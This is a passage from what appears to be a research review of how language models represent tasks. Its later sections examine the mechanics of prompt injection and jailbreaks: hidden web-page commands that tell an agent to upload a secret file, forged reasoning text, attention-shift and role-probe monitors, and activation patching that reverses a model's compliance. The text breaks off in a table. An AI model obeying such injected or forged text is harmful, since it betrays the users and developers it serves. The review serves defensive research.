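If the difference encodes the operation, the model's answer should shift from "j" towards "h". A push towards the number 2 could not cause this shift, because 2 is not an answer to the question about letters. Shan calculated a separate difference for each of 16 numbers and always paired each difference with a letter at another place in the sequence.

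The change closed 55% of the gap between the two operations. Random vectors of the same length closed about 3%, but differences taken from a wrong pair of operations closed 29%, so about half of the effect was not specific to the right operation. Only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations passed both rounds of testing, though the model did most of the tasks too unreliably for Shan to test the others properly.

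An additive effect could explain even the successful combination. The difference between "before" and "after" might be a general push towards earlier symbols, which would favour "h" over "j" without changing the operation. The existing experiments show that task signals affect later heads and that some of this effect is specific to the task. But none varies the task and the input together as the table requires, so gating is likely but unproven.

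### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that an intervention can work even when the relevant information, here the answer rather than the identity of the task, seems to be unreadable. The study covered 12 tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. It compared accuracy with a function vector added to how often the logit lens placed the answer among the top ten tokens at the best layer without the vector.

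With a success threshold of 10% for each measure, the vector and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In ten others only the vector succeeded, and in three only the lens did. The most striking case was naming capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the vector gave 88% accuracy but the lens found the answer only 5.6% of the time.

Some of this gap reflects the limits of the lens. A two-layer probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in Gemma, the probe succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the lens. Three of the other five cases involved naming an object's colour. The probe scored well on those too, but so did a control probe that Nadaf trained on shuffled labels, because there are few colours to choose from. The test therefore cannot show whether the colour was readable.

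The scoring may explain more of the gap. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas the lens succeeded only if it found the answer's first token immediately. When Nadaf applied the lens after adding the vector, it still found the answer in fewer than 8% of cases at any layer for capitals in Llama. But at the last layer, the lens shows roughly what the model is about to write, and the steered model wrote the right capital 88% of the time. The answer was probably there in a form the scoring missed, or came a token or two later.

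Function vectors cannot be working mainly by adding the answer's own tokens to the output. Even when a vector gave more than 90% accuracy, decoding it with the logit lens produced fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of its top 50 tokens were right answers for the task. The vectors also worked best in early layers, around the sixth or seventh of 32 for capitals in Llama, which leaves most of the network to turn them into an answer.

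Nadaf suggests that vectors in Llama and Gemma change how later layers route information, while those in Mistral write more of the answer directly into the residual stream. In the instruction-trained Mistral model, adding the colour vector raised the lens's success rate from 1% to 92%. Nadaf did not test which heads were responsible, and the scoring problem also affects the comparison between model families.

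Someone monitoring a model with the logit lens can see a lexical task head producing "Python" or "companies", but a function vector that changes the task just as effectively can look like noise.

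## When the task is represented and how long it lasts

The information a monitor can read from a model's activations also depends on which layer and which position in the text it reads. A task representation can form early in the layers, early in the text, both or neither. Suppose a model's representation of the task "give opposites" first forms at layer 14 of 32, at the colon before its answer. It has formed early in the layers, with more than half still to run, but late in the text, because the model has already read the whole prompt.

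### Hiding the examples partway up

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which a model no longer needs its examples. They gave models five translated sentences followed by a new sentence to translate between English and French. The labels in the prompt were just "Q:" and "A:", so they gave no hint of the task. The lower layers could attend to the examples as usual, but from a chosen layer upwards the researchers blocked attention to them. An attention head normally scores an earlier position j by multiplying two vectors, and the block adds a term m to that score:

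score = qᵢ·kⱼ + m, where m = −∞ if j lies in the examples and 0 otherwise

A score of −∞ gives an attention weight of zero. In layers above the block, the model can use only the information that other positions took from the examples in lower layers. If it still translates well, those positions must already encode the task.

The researchers repeated the test with the block starting at each layer. When it started at an early layer, the models hardly translated. Performance jumped as the starting point moved through a few middle layers, often by more than 80% of the model's best score. Past those layers, the examples made little difference. A similar pattern appeared when StarCoder2, a model trained on code, wrote Python programs.

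| Model | Task | Layers in the model | Examples stop mattering at about layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | French to English | 32 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English to French | 32 | 16 |
| BLOOM 3B | Translation | 30 | 15–20 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Translation | 32 | 25 |
| StarCoder2 7B | Python programs | 30 | 20–23 |

The model might have stopped needing any earlier text by that point. An earlier version of the study, *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), tested this by also hiding the sentence to be translated. GPT-Neo and the first Llama then never returned to normal performance, no matter which layer the hiding started from. In Llama 3.1, hiding only the new sentence still hurt performance at much later layers than hiding the examples did. This suggests that Llama 3.1 stops needing the examples before it stops needing the sentence, as the early-formation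 claim predicts.

The result has three limitations. The block shows when useful information reaches the later positions but not what form it takes, and some of it could be a half-finished translation instead of a separate signal for the task. The block also left the model's own output visible. Once the model has written a few French words, they show the task as clearly as the examples did, although the first word has no such help. Finally, the sharp jump seems to require a task the model does well. Llama 2 was poor at code, and its performance at writing programs rose only gradually as the block moved up.

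### Other tests of depth

Newer studies put the task at different depths, largely because they measure different things. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) decoded predicted tokens from a model's intermediate activations, as the logit lens does, while the model did arithmetic. Numbers became much more common among the predictions around layer 9, but a number became the top prediction only in the last layer, layer 44. The early rise may mean that the model has recognised a numerical task, but it doesn't show that the model has identified whether to add or multiply.

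*Investigating Task Modulation in Reading Through Large Language Models* (Ling and Fyshe, 2026) used instructions instead of examples, giving several models the same sentences with prompts for six language tasks. The tasks changed the geometry of the sentences' activations as early as the lower layers. Even in the final layers, however, the activations for different tasks shared more than 60% of their information, and probes could still read features that the task did not need. Some early difference is unavoidable because the words of a sentence can attend to any instruction that comes before them, so a model could show this difference without having worked out what the instruction asks for.

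The most recent paper, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025), builds on a distinction from *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) between recognising a task and learning a new link between inputs and answers. Yang and colleagues define recognition as finding out which answers are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and learning as finding out which texts go with which answer. They scored each attention head on how strongly its output pointed towards the possible answers as a group, and separately on how well it favoured the right answer over the others.

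Removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B cut the share of its answers that came from the allowed set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but left most answers within the set, so the two kinds of head have different functions. The recognition heads lay deeper in the network than the learning heads, which is the opposite of the order their names suggest.

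The scoring method probably explains much of this. A head counts as a recognition head if it pushes the output towards the answer words, and a model needs that push mainly near the end. Yang and colleagues located the point where the task restricts the answer, while Sia and colleagues located the point where information about the task has arrived, so both can be right about the same model. The change may also be gradual, since *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that task vectors work better as the layers extract more information from the examples.

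*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) directly measured the gap between when information appears in a model and when the model uses it, though for the next item in a list and not for a whole task. A model that handles images and text listed the matching panels of a picture, and it settled on each next panel several layers after a probe could predict it. At the comma after each item, a probe on layer 18 could predict the next panel 98% of the time. Hiding that panel from layer 20 upwards still made the model skip to the following match in 72% of lists, compared with 3% when the panel was hidden from layer 25 upwards. Between layers 20 and 23, the attention heads that attended to the panels also shifted towards the next one. Its share of their attention rose from 22% to 62%, while the share for each other matching panel fell from 23% to 7%.

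### The colon before the answer

Position in the text matters even more. Li and colleagues found that a probe can identify the task at nearly every formatting token, but that only the activation at the colon just before an answer sets the task when copied into a prompt without examples. They call representations that transfer in this way "transferrable".

They first tested whether the activation at the colon improves as the prompt includes more examples. They extracted it from prompts with between 0 and 32 examples, patched it into prompts with none, and compared the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy when it could read the examples. In Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, activations from prompts with more examples produced higher accuracy on 12 of 14 tasks. This improvement roughly matched the improvement in the model's ordinary answers, which suggests that a single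 activation can combine evidence from many examples.

The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, as in "snake, gold, indigo", where the answer is "two". The models counted more accurately with more examples, but even with 32 the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that it may not condense into one activation or that an injected activation may be unable to restart. Which tasks resist transfer depends partly on the model. In Qwen3 models, four tasks fell below the same threshold, including translating from English to French and choosing the first of five words.

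Neither representation appears until the model has read at least one complete example. After that, the task's identity remains readable, while the working representation appears at each colon before an answer and mostly disappears in between.

Differences in vocabulary cannot explain all of the probe's success, because accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues limited the test to nine list tasks that share a vocabulary. They also trained classifiers on the other formatting tokens and tested them at the final colon of new prompts. For 27B Gemma, the classifiers recognised the list operations about 75% to 80% of the time and every other task perfectly. The colon seems to hold the same information about the task's identity as the other tokens, plus something that lets it set the task.

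The division is not absolute. The researchers could partly restore some tasks by moving an activation to the final colon from the colon after "Q", which comes before the question. The remaining tokens in Qwen3 produced a few apparent successes, but in some of these tasks the answer can simply begin with the first word of the question.

### How far one representation reaches

If the answer is long, a task vector has to last while the model generates it. Li and colleagues tested this with prompts that set a different task for each word. For example, given "upper, Greece, artists", the model had to answer "lower, Athens, artistes", which are the opposite of the first word, the capital of the second and the French translation of the third.

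The vector from the colon produced the first answer but not the later ones. Its effect lasted longer on some tasks where one rule covered the whole answer, such as an operation on an entire list. The models seem not to represent the later tasks until they reach them. When the researchers took activations from the commas in a prompt with examples and patched them into the matching commas of a prompt without examples, the models got 20% to 46% of the next answers right, depending on the model, and no more than 2% at any later position. When they patched the colon's activation into a comma instead, the models got less than 0.5% of the next answers right.

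Even the best of these figures is well below what the same method achieves for a single task. Li and colleagues think the full representation of a later task may be spread over the colon and the comma. Their main caveat about the study is that patching one token at one layer at a time would miss such a representation. Overwriting an activation in a middle layer may also destroy information that the lower layers put there. Function vectors, which are added to the activation instead of overwriting it, showed the same pattern in Qwen3, but the researchers could not get them to work in Gemma 3.

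There is good evidence that a model can tell tasks apart long before it answers, but much less that it forms a working representation early and keeps it. The study also set its tasks through examples instead of instructions, as most work on task vectors does, and its longer answers split neatly into separate items, unlike a summary.

### The cost of an earlier task

An earlier task can affect a later answer whether or not the model keeps that task active, because the task's text remains in the conversation. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by giving models six questions with correct answers from one task, then a single question from another. They compared accuracy on the last question with accuracy when the same question was asked alone. The table shows the relative change in accuracy when the last question was about abstract algebra.

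| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Answering questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |
| Judging film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Algebra (no switch) | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |

Most task switches hurt performance, but the margins of error are wide, at more than 11 points either way for GPT-3.5 when it switched from news. Mistral got better at algebra after film reviews. Changes were much smaller when the last question asked for a judgement on a film review. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak link between the size of the loss and how different the two tasks were.

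They also proposed a measure that needs no correct answers. Let r be the answer the model gives to the question u on its own, and h the earlier conversation. Then

sensitivity = average of log [P(r | u) / P(r | u, h)]

A positive value means that the history made the original answer less likely. When Mistral switched from film reviews to algebra, the value was 0.83, so the probability of the original answer fell by a geometric average factor of about 2.3 (e^0.83). Mistral's accuracy still rose. The largest value in these tests, 31.5, came from Llama answering algebra questions after other algebra questions, with no task switch. The measure detects any influence of the history, including a harmless change in how the model words its answer.

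Comparing with a question on its own raises another problem, because the history also makes the prompt longer. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, kept a history in both conditions and changed only its task:

switch cost = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

If a model scored 80 on questions about images after similar questions, but 30 after a few maths questions, its switch cost would be 100 × (30 − 80) / 80 = −62.5%. The largest reported loss was almost the same, −62.6%, when GPT-4.1 mini went from three multiple-choice maths questions to simple questions about images.

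The switch cost depended heavily on the direction of the switch. The next table gives the average switch cost between tasks with and without images, after one and after five earlier examples.

| Model | Text to image, 1 example | Text to image, 5 examples | Image to text, 1 example | Image to text, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | −19% | −35% | +1% | −5% |
| Gemma 3n | −19% | −43% | −2% | −8% |
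| Qwen3-VL | −20% | −29% | +1% | −1% |
| Pixtral | −13% | −19% | +1% | −3% |

Kawarada and colleagues suggest that a long run of text locks the models into a text-only way of working, so that they neglect the image. Their examples suggest a milder problem in many cases. After maths questions, GPT-4.1 mini was evidently still answering questions about images, but in the wrong format. It lost credit for answering one with "Yes, the leaves are large." instead of "yes", and its average answer on that dataset grew from 1.7 words to 3.7.

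In the baseline both studies use, earlier examples of the same task teach the model the task and the expected format, so part of the "switch cost" is the loss of that help. Neither study can separate this loss from interference by the old task.

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, varied these two influences independently. They trained small transformers to predict numbers from either a linear rule or a quadratic one, then gave them prompts that switched from one rule to the other partway through. With the number of quadratic examples held constant, more linear examples before them made the quadratic predictions worse. More quadratic examples reduced the error, but each additional one helped less. Models trained on linear rules first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest on quadratic questions, perhaps just because the quadratic training was more recent. None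 of the training prompts contained a change of rule, so a large language model, whose training data contains many, may handle such changes better.

### Old information that keeps competing

Earlier text can interfere even when the task stays the same. In psychology, proactive interference means that something a person learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for it by giving them a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and then asking for the latest value in each category.

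As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number doubled. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but context window size made no significant difference. At first, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As updates increased, they came from further back, and eventually the models also gave values that had never appeared.

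Longer streams are also harder to search, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed stream and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when reporting two categories but scored below 5% when reporting all 46, so length can't be the only cause. But reporting more categories also gives the model more to do, which is different from giving it more outdated values per category.

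Telling the models to forget the earlier updates, or to focus on the latest, barely helped. One likely reason is that some attention heads draw on earlier text whether or not it is useful. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a set of such heads. With distracting text present, switching these heads off improved accuracy in five of six models, by 1.5 to 7.9 points. Without distracting text, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The improvement shows that part of the interference comes from what the model retrieves while it answers.

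### The likeness to human switch costs

An earlier task can make a model worse at the next one, as it can in people, and more exposure to the old task tends to make the effect larger. Models and people can also make similar errors. In the game-based experiment *Gearshift Fellowship* (2025), people were 525 milliseconds slower and 14 percentage points less accurate just after a change of task, and some of their errors came from applying the old rule. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found a comparable weakness in models on a text version of the Wisconsin card sort, where the rule changes without warning. The models adapted badly and became less accurate as the test went on, though the study left out models that reason before they answer.

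Capable models can hold on to one task for a long time. In the n-back test, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models made errors that fit a different value of n, so they were doing the wrong task quite consistently. The best models reached 90% accuracy when n was 8 or 9, and 85% when it was 10.

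*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different form of interference by giving 54 open models a text version of the Stroop task, with a written label in place of coloured ink. When word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, compared with a fall from 98% to 93% in people. The models answered with the distracting word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Conflict mostly slows people down. A transformer runs the same layers for every token however hard the choice is, so unless it writes out reasoning first, the interference can only show up in its answer.

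The comparison fails most clearly over preparation. A person who knows which task comes next can get ready during the gap between trials, and the old task set has time to fade. A model does no computation between messages, so if the text is the same, a day's delay doesn't change the input it starts from. The nearest equivalent to a longer gap is more text before the answer, which gives the model extra computation but also adds words that could help or distract it. None of these experiments varied the amount of text the way psychologists vary preparation time, so they provide no counterpart in models to the residual switch cost.

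A switch cost in a model does not prove that a task representation has persisted, because the model can work out the old task again from the text each time it answers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models assemble much of the task just before using it. If so, a command in a web page can influence any later answer while the command remains in the context, even if it did not take over when the model first read it.

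## How prompt injection changes the task

When an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden command, its context holds two instructions, one from the user and one from the attacker. The command comes after the user's request, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the command cannot change the activations at the request's tokens. If an injection replaces a task representation, it must do so at later tokens, either in the injected text or where the model produces its answer.

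The model might follow an injected command instead of the user's request because it mistakes the command for the user's words, because it attends more to the command than to the request, or because of something that happens only in the last layers before the answer. Researchers have looked for all three causes, mostly in separate experiments.

### Who seems to be speaking

Ye and colleagues attribute prompt injection to role confusion, in which a model assigns text to the role it sounds like instead of the role specified by the tags that open and close it. On this account, the model gives a command in a web page the user's authority because the command sounds like something a user would write.

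Their role probes learned from identical text in the tags of five roles, so they could not rely on wording. For each model, the researchers used 250 passages of web text and trained a probe at each layer to predict the role from the activation at a single token. For a token t with activation hₜ, the probe gives

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

and similar scores for the other roles, such as Toolness.

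The probes could identify the roles in a conversation even though they weren't trained on conversations. In a chat about growing tomatoes, they gave gpt-oss-20b's private reasoning an average score of 85% for the reasoning role. That score was 83% after the researchers removed every tag. It was 85% after they wrapped the whole chat in user tags, and the reasoning's score for the user role was only 2%. The probes had learned to detect the effect of tags but also responded to style, so tags and style must affect the activations in similar ways.

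When an attacker hijacks an agent, a tool returns text that sounds like a user wrote it. The researchers imitated this by wrapping 200 conversations in tool tags. The table gives the average scores of the users' messages in the middle layers.

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
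| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under tool tags stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it would have been close to zero if tags determined the role. Other layers showed a similar pattern. The tags may still leave a trace that these probes miss, because each probe reads only a few directions in the activations. A probe trained on user-style text in both kinds of tag might recover the true source.

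To test whether role confusion predicts successful attacks, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia page. Each page hid the same command to upload a secret file, but the text around the command came in 212 versions. Some versions attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to the assistant or a tool, and some gave no source. They measured the command's average Userness before the agent responded to it. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest.

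Versions that named the user might simply have been better attacks. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that included the declared role:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if user) − 0.64 (if tool)

For a given declared role, an increase of 0.1 in Userness is associated with odds of success about 1.8 times as high (e^0.601). But versions with the same declared role still differed in formatting, which could affect Userness and success separately. The researchers varied the text and measured Userness and success, but did not change the role representation directly.

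Their experiments with forged reasoning show more clearly that style matters. They took harmful requests and added text that imitated a model's private reasoning, then had another model rewrite the forgeries in plainer language while keeping the argument. The rewriting lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 10% and, in gpt-oss-20b, lowered the forged text's score for the reasoning role from 79% to 29%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and those with plausible ones 63%. We would expect these results if the model treated the text as conclusions it had already reached.

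Role confusion does not guarantee that an injection will succeed, however. In the researchers' tests with web pages, most models almost never obeyed a plain hidden command. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to training on familiar attacks, which would let a model reject a command even if it has misjudged the source.

Role confusion could also explain prompt injection without assuming that the injection replaces the agent's task. An agent whose task is to carry out the user's requests could keep that task but mistake the hidden command for one of those requests, which would completely change its output.

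### Which instruction gets attention

Even if a model attributes an injected command to the user, the command still competes with the user's real request. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked for this competition by adding up each attention head's attention from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction. In some heads, this total was much lower when the prompt contained an injection, and attention had shifted to the injected instruction. They call this the distraction effect.

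A prompt injection strongly reduces attention to the original instruction in only a few heads. The researchers compared 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences plus a basic injection, and kept the heads in which attention to the instruction differed by a wide margin. In Llama 3 8B, these made up about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three of 1,024. When they compared several styles of attack, the ones that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction across the model's heads.

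Part of the drop occurs because a head's attention weights always sum to 1. A new instruction therefore takes weight from the old one even if the head scores the old one the same as before. Suppose the user's instruction has a raw weight of 4 and the rest of the prompt totals 1. The instruction then gets 4/5, or 80%, of the attention. Adding an injected instruction with a raw weight of 4 reduces this to 4/9, or 44%. The user's request still contributes to the head's output, so a drop in attention does not mean that the model has lost the request.

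It also doesn't mean that the attack will succeed. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) sorted 2,000 attacks on each of two models by whether the model followed the injected instruction, then compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance.

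| Signal | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention leaving the instruction | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

In both models, the attention shift was the best predictor of whether an attack succeeded. Successful attacks also scored higher than failed ones on the role probe, which Gupta and Tembey adapted to measure how much injected text resembles system text. They scored lower on the probe that detects whether an injection is present, perhaps because blatant attacks are easier to recognise and to resist.

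A model can also recognise an attack and still not defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite 2026 work by Dong and others on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

The link between attention and success is only a correlation, since the successful and failed attacks used different texts. The researchers also measured attention just before the answer, so the shift may partly reflect that the model was already about to follow the injected instruction.

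The pattern is less consistent in agents, which read long tool outputs. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the attention shift in five models. On short, single-turn prompts, the shift distinguished attacks from harmless text with an average score of 0.97 on the same scale. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, the score was 0.57, close to chance.

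In one small model, Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction when the agent's input contained an attack. A classifier that could use both increases and decreases in attention averaged 0.94 across the five models after training on AgentDojo. Attacks therefore change attention in agents, but often not in the way Hung and colleagues describe. The test had only 51 samples, and Kawasaki and Lee did not separate successful attacks from failed ones, so some of the extra attention to the user's instruction may come from cases where the attack failed.

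Changing attention directly gives better evidence that attention matters. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a learned gate to each attention head and left the rest of the model unchanged. The gate multiplies the raw weight of untrusted text by a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a gate of 0.1 would reduce the injected instruction's weight from 4 to 0.4 and raise the user's share from 44% to at least 74%.

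The researchers designed these gates as a defence, and gpt-oss-20b obeyed far fewer injected instructions with them on. Its Userness scores for injected text also fell, and probes identified text from tools more accurately. This suggests that the role a model assigns to text depends partly on attention, so the two explanations overlap. A minority of the gates increased attention to untrusted text instead of reducing it. When the researchers left only those gates on, the model flagged 28% of injections in a set of emails, up from 11%.

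The experiment shows that limiting attention to untrusted text can prevent a model from following it, but not that an attack on an unmodified model succeeds by capturing attention. The gates also receive a correct label for every piece of text, which is information the unmodified model fails to use reliably.

### Where a patch reverses compliance

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to look for the layers where a model turns these differences in role and attention into an answer. They gave five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters developer instructions to act as customer-service agents and decline unrelated requests. They then tried to make the models abandon those instructions through attacks in the user's own message.

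A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer of Qwen3 4B. Its success at layer 1 is unsurprising, because the last token can already attend to every word of the prompt there, and the attacks contained distinctive words. When those words were disguised by replacing letters with digits, a classifier at layer 1 did badly, but one at layer 24 still worked.

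The researchers next took runs in which Qwen3 4B had obeyed an attack. At one layer, they replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt with the average activation from runs in which the model had resisted. They also tried replacing only the output of that layer's attention module or MLP. The table shows how often the model then resisted.

| Layer | Whole residual stream | Attention output only | MLP output only |
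|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 16 | 16% | 6% | 10% |
| 24 | 90% | 21% | 21% |
| 28 | 89% | 7% | 21% |
| 36 | 88% | 7% | 18% |

Patches up to layer 18 had little effect, but the rate rose sharply from layer 19 and peaked at layer 24 of 36. Across all five models, the peak came between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers. An attack can therefore be decodable many layers before a patch at the last token can reverse its effect. This loosely resembles late selection in monkeys, where irrelevant motion reached the prefrontal cortex but had little influence on the choice.

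A large enough change to an activation might disrupt any answer, so the researchers ran controls at layer 24. The average activation from resisting runs reversed compliance more often than averages from harmless prompts, averages from other obedient runs, or random vectors of the same size.

Another test used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted across repeated runs, which rules out differences between prompts as the explanation. The model resisted 57% of the time without a patch, 93% with the average from resisting runs, 54% with the average from obedient runs, and 15% with a random vector. No patch up to layer 16 changed the rate by more than 9 percentage points.

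This control also limits what the main result can mean. A model computes the same last-token activation every time it reads the same prompt, so when identical prompts led to different outcomes, the difference must have come from random sampling of output tokens. For these prompts, the layer 24 activation made resistance more or less likely but did not determine whether the model resisted.

Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a leverage point, not the place where the model first computes its decision. Replacing the output of that layer's attention module or MLP reversed only 21% of cases, while replacing the whole residual stream reversed 90%, so most of the signal must have come from earlier layers.

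Some of the effect probably depends on how the answer begins. Layer 36 is the last layer, so a patch there can directly change only the first token of the answer. It still reversed compliance 88% of the time, which suggests that the first token often determines whether the model obeys or refuses. Layer 36 is a poor place to study the attack itself, though, because random vectors reversed compliance there as often as the average vector from resisting runs on two public sets of attacks. Any disruption of the first token may therefore be enough to reverse compliance.

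### Where the effect weakens

The 90% figure comes from attacks that the researchers wrote for one situation. They also tested Qwen3 4B on varied attacks from two public collections. In that test, averages from resisting runs on the same collections reversed at most 12% of cases. The peak was still at layer 24, where a random vector reversed about 1%. Averages from the customer-service test reversed more, 19%, so a mismatch between the two sets of prompts does not explain the drop.

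On two other public collections, whose attacks are more alike, patches at layer 24 reversed 70% and 66% of cases, compared with 13% and 32% for random vectors. Wen and colleagues conclude that the location is stable and that the size of the effect depends on how varied the attacks are. However, the location is well established only for cases that a patch can reverse. On the most varied attacks, neither kind of average reversed more than 19% of cases, and different layers may control the rest.

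The results are also mixed when the attack arrives inside a retrieved document, such as a web page. On 600 such prompts, the average from resisting runs reversed 43% of cases at layer 36, but so did a random vector. The researchers think the average contained too much information about the documents' many topics. On a separate, smaller set, the average from runs that resisted direct attacks reversed 42 of 44 cases at layer 24.

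In the customer-service test, the patched model gave coherent refusals. The developer had asked it to decline unrelated requests, so a refusal there means the model has returned to its instructions. An agent summarising a web page, however, should ignore the hidden command and finish the summary. Refusing would stop the attack without restoring the user's task, so the patch may add a refusal without settling which task the model represents.

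The effect was much weaker when Qwen3 4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, with the best patch, at layer 31, reversing 21% of cases. In Qwen3 30B, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the best patch reversed 6%, compared with 4% for a random vector. Wen and colleagues suggest that in a reasoning model the commitment to obey builds up over many tokens, so the last token of the prompt is not the right place to intervene.

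In agents, they found that patching did no better than a random vector at any layer, whether they patched the last token of the prompt or the token at which the agent began the attacker's action. Mistral 7B carried out the attacker's action in 36 of 62 cases on one set of simulated tasks and 10 of 24 on another. At layer 16 on the larger set, patching the action token reversed 28% of cases, and a random vector reversed 31%. A probe could still detect the attacks perfectly from the first layer.

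Another probe was meant to distinguish runs in which the agent obeyed from runs in which it resisted. Chance is 0.5, and the probe's best score was 0.72 on the larger set and 0.54 on the smaller one. The agent may settle on the attacker's action over several steps, or the relevant state may be spread across many tokens. The samples are too small to distinguish these possibilities.

### What an early null result can hide

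Wen and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, so their main result may not count against the early-formation claim, even though changing the early layers hardly affected the outcome. The earlier tokens, including those in the developer's instructions and the attack, kept their original activations, and the last token could still attend to them in every layer above the patch.

For example, suppose that attention adds 1 unit in favour of obeying the injected instruction to the last token in each layer from 17 to 24, and that the model obeys if the final total is above 4. A patch that sets the total to 0 after layer 8 has no effect, because the total is already 0 and the later layers still add 8. The same patch after layer 24 removes all 8, so the model doesn't obey. These results would be the same whether the attack's tokens formed a working task representation at layer 3 or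 at layer 16. The experiment shows only when the last token has gathered the relevant information, which may be long after another token first held it.

There is direct evidence that models form such representations at earlier tokens. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied instructions in OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters, using pairs of tasks that share the same query. For example, given an animal, the model has to either name its typical colour or say whether it can fly. The instruction came before the animal, so the activation at the instruction's final punctuation mark could not contain anything about the animal.

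The researchers copied activations from that punctuation mark into a filler token before the same query in a prompt with no instruction. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model had therefore stored usable information about the task before it read the query.

Patching two layers together often helped more than the separate effects would suggest:

effect of layers i and j together > effect of layer i + effect of layer j

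In the flying task, for example, layers 3 and 7 worked much better together than either did alone. An experiment that patches one layer at a time can therefore miss part of a task representation even when it patches the right token. Wen and colleagues' early patches covered only one layer at a time and only the last token.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that information took different routes through the later layers depending on the task representation formed earlier. They describe these representations as circuit selectors, which is close to what the control claim predicts. The base models formed these representations too, but only models further trained on instructions used them to select a route.

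These results differ from those of Li and colleagues, who found that an activation usually set the task only at the colon just before the answer. They used prompts with examples instead of instructions and patched one layer at a time. Instructions may produce a working representation earlier in the prompt, or single-layer patches may have been too weak to reveal an early one.

If the same process occurs during an attack, the user's request and the injected command would each produce a task representation at their own tokens. The model would hold both when it begins to answer, and the attack would succeed by making the last token draw on the injected command's representation. Bigoulaeva and colleagues gave their models one short instruction at a time, so they did not test what happens when two instructions conflict.

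## Whether jailbreaks change the task or block refusal

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker is usually someone else who wants something different. A jailbroken model that complies is doing what its user asked, so a jailbreak could block the refusal without replacing the task.

### Three explanations

In task replacement, the attack makes the model represent the request as a different, harmless task, such as completing a computer program, so nothing triggers a refusal.

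Under untriggered refusal, the model recognises that the request is harmful, but this recognition does not set off a refusal.

Refusal is outweighed when recognizing a harmful request triggers refusal, but a competing task, such as staying in character, influences the output more.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern inside the model just before it answers.

| Explanation | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Effect of strengthening the harm signal |
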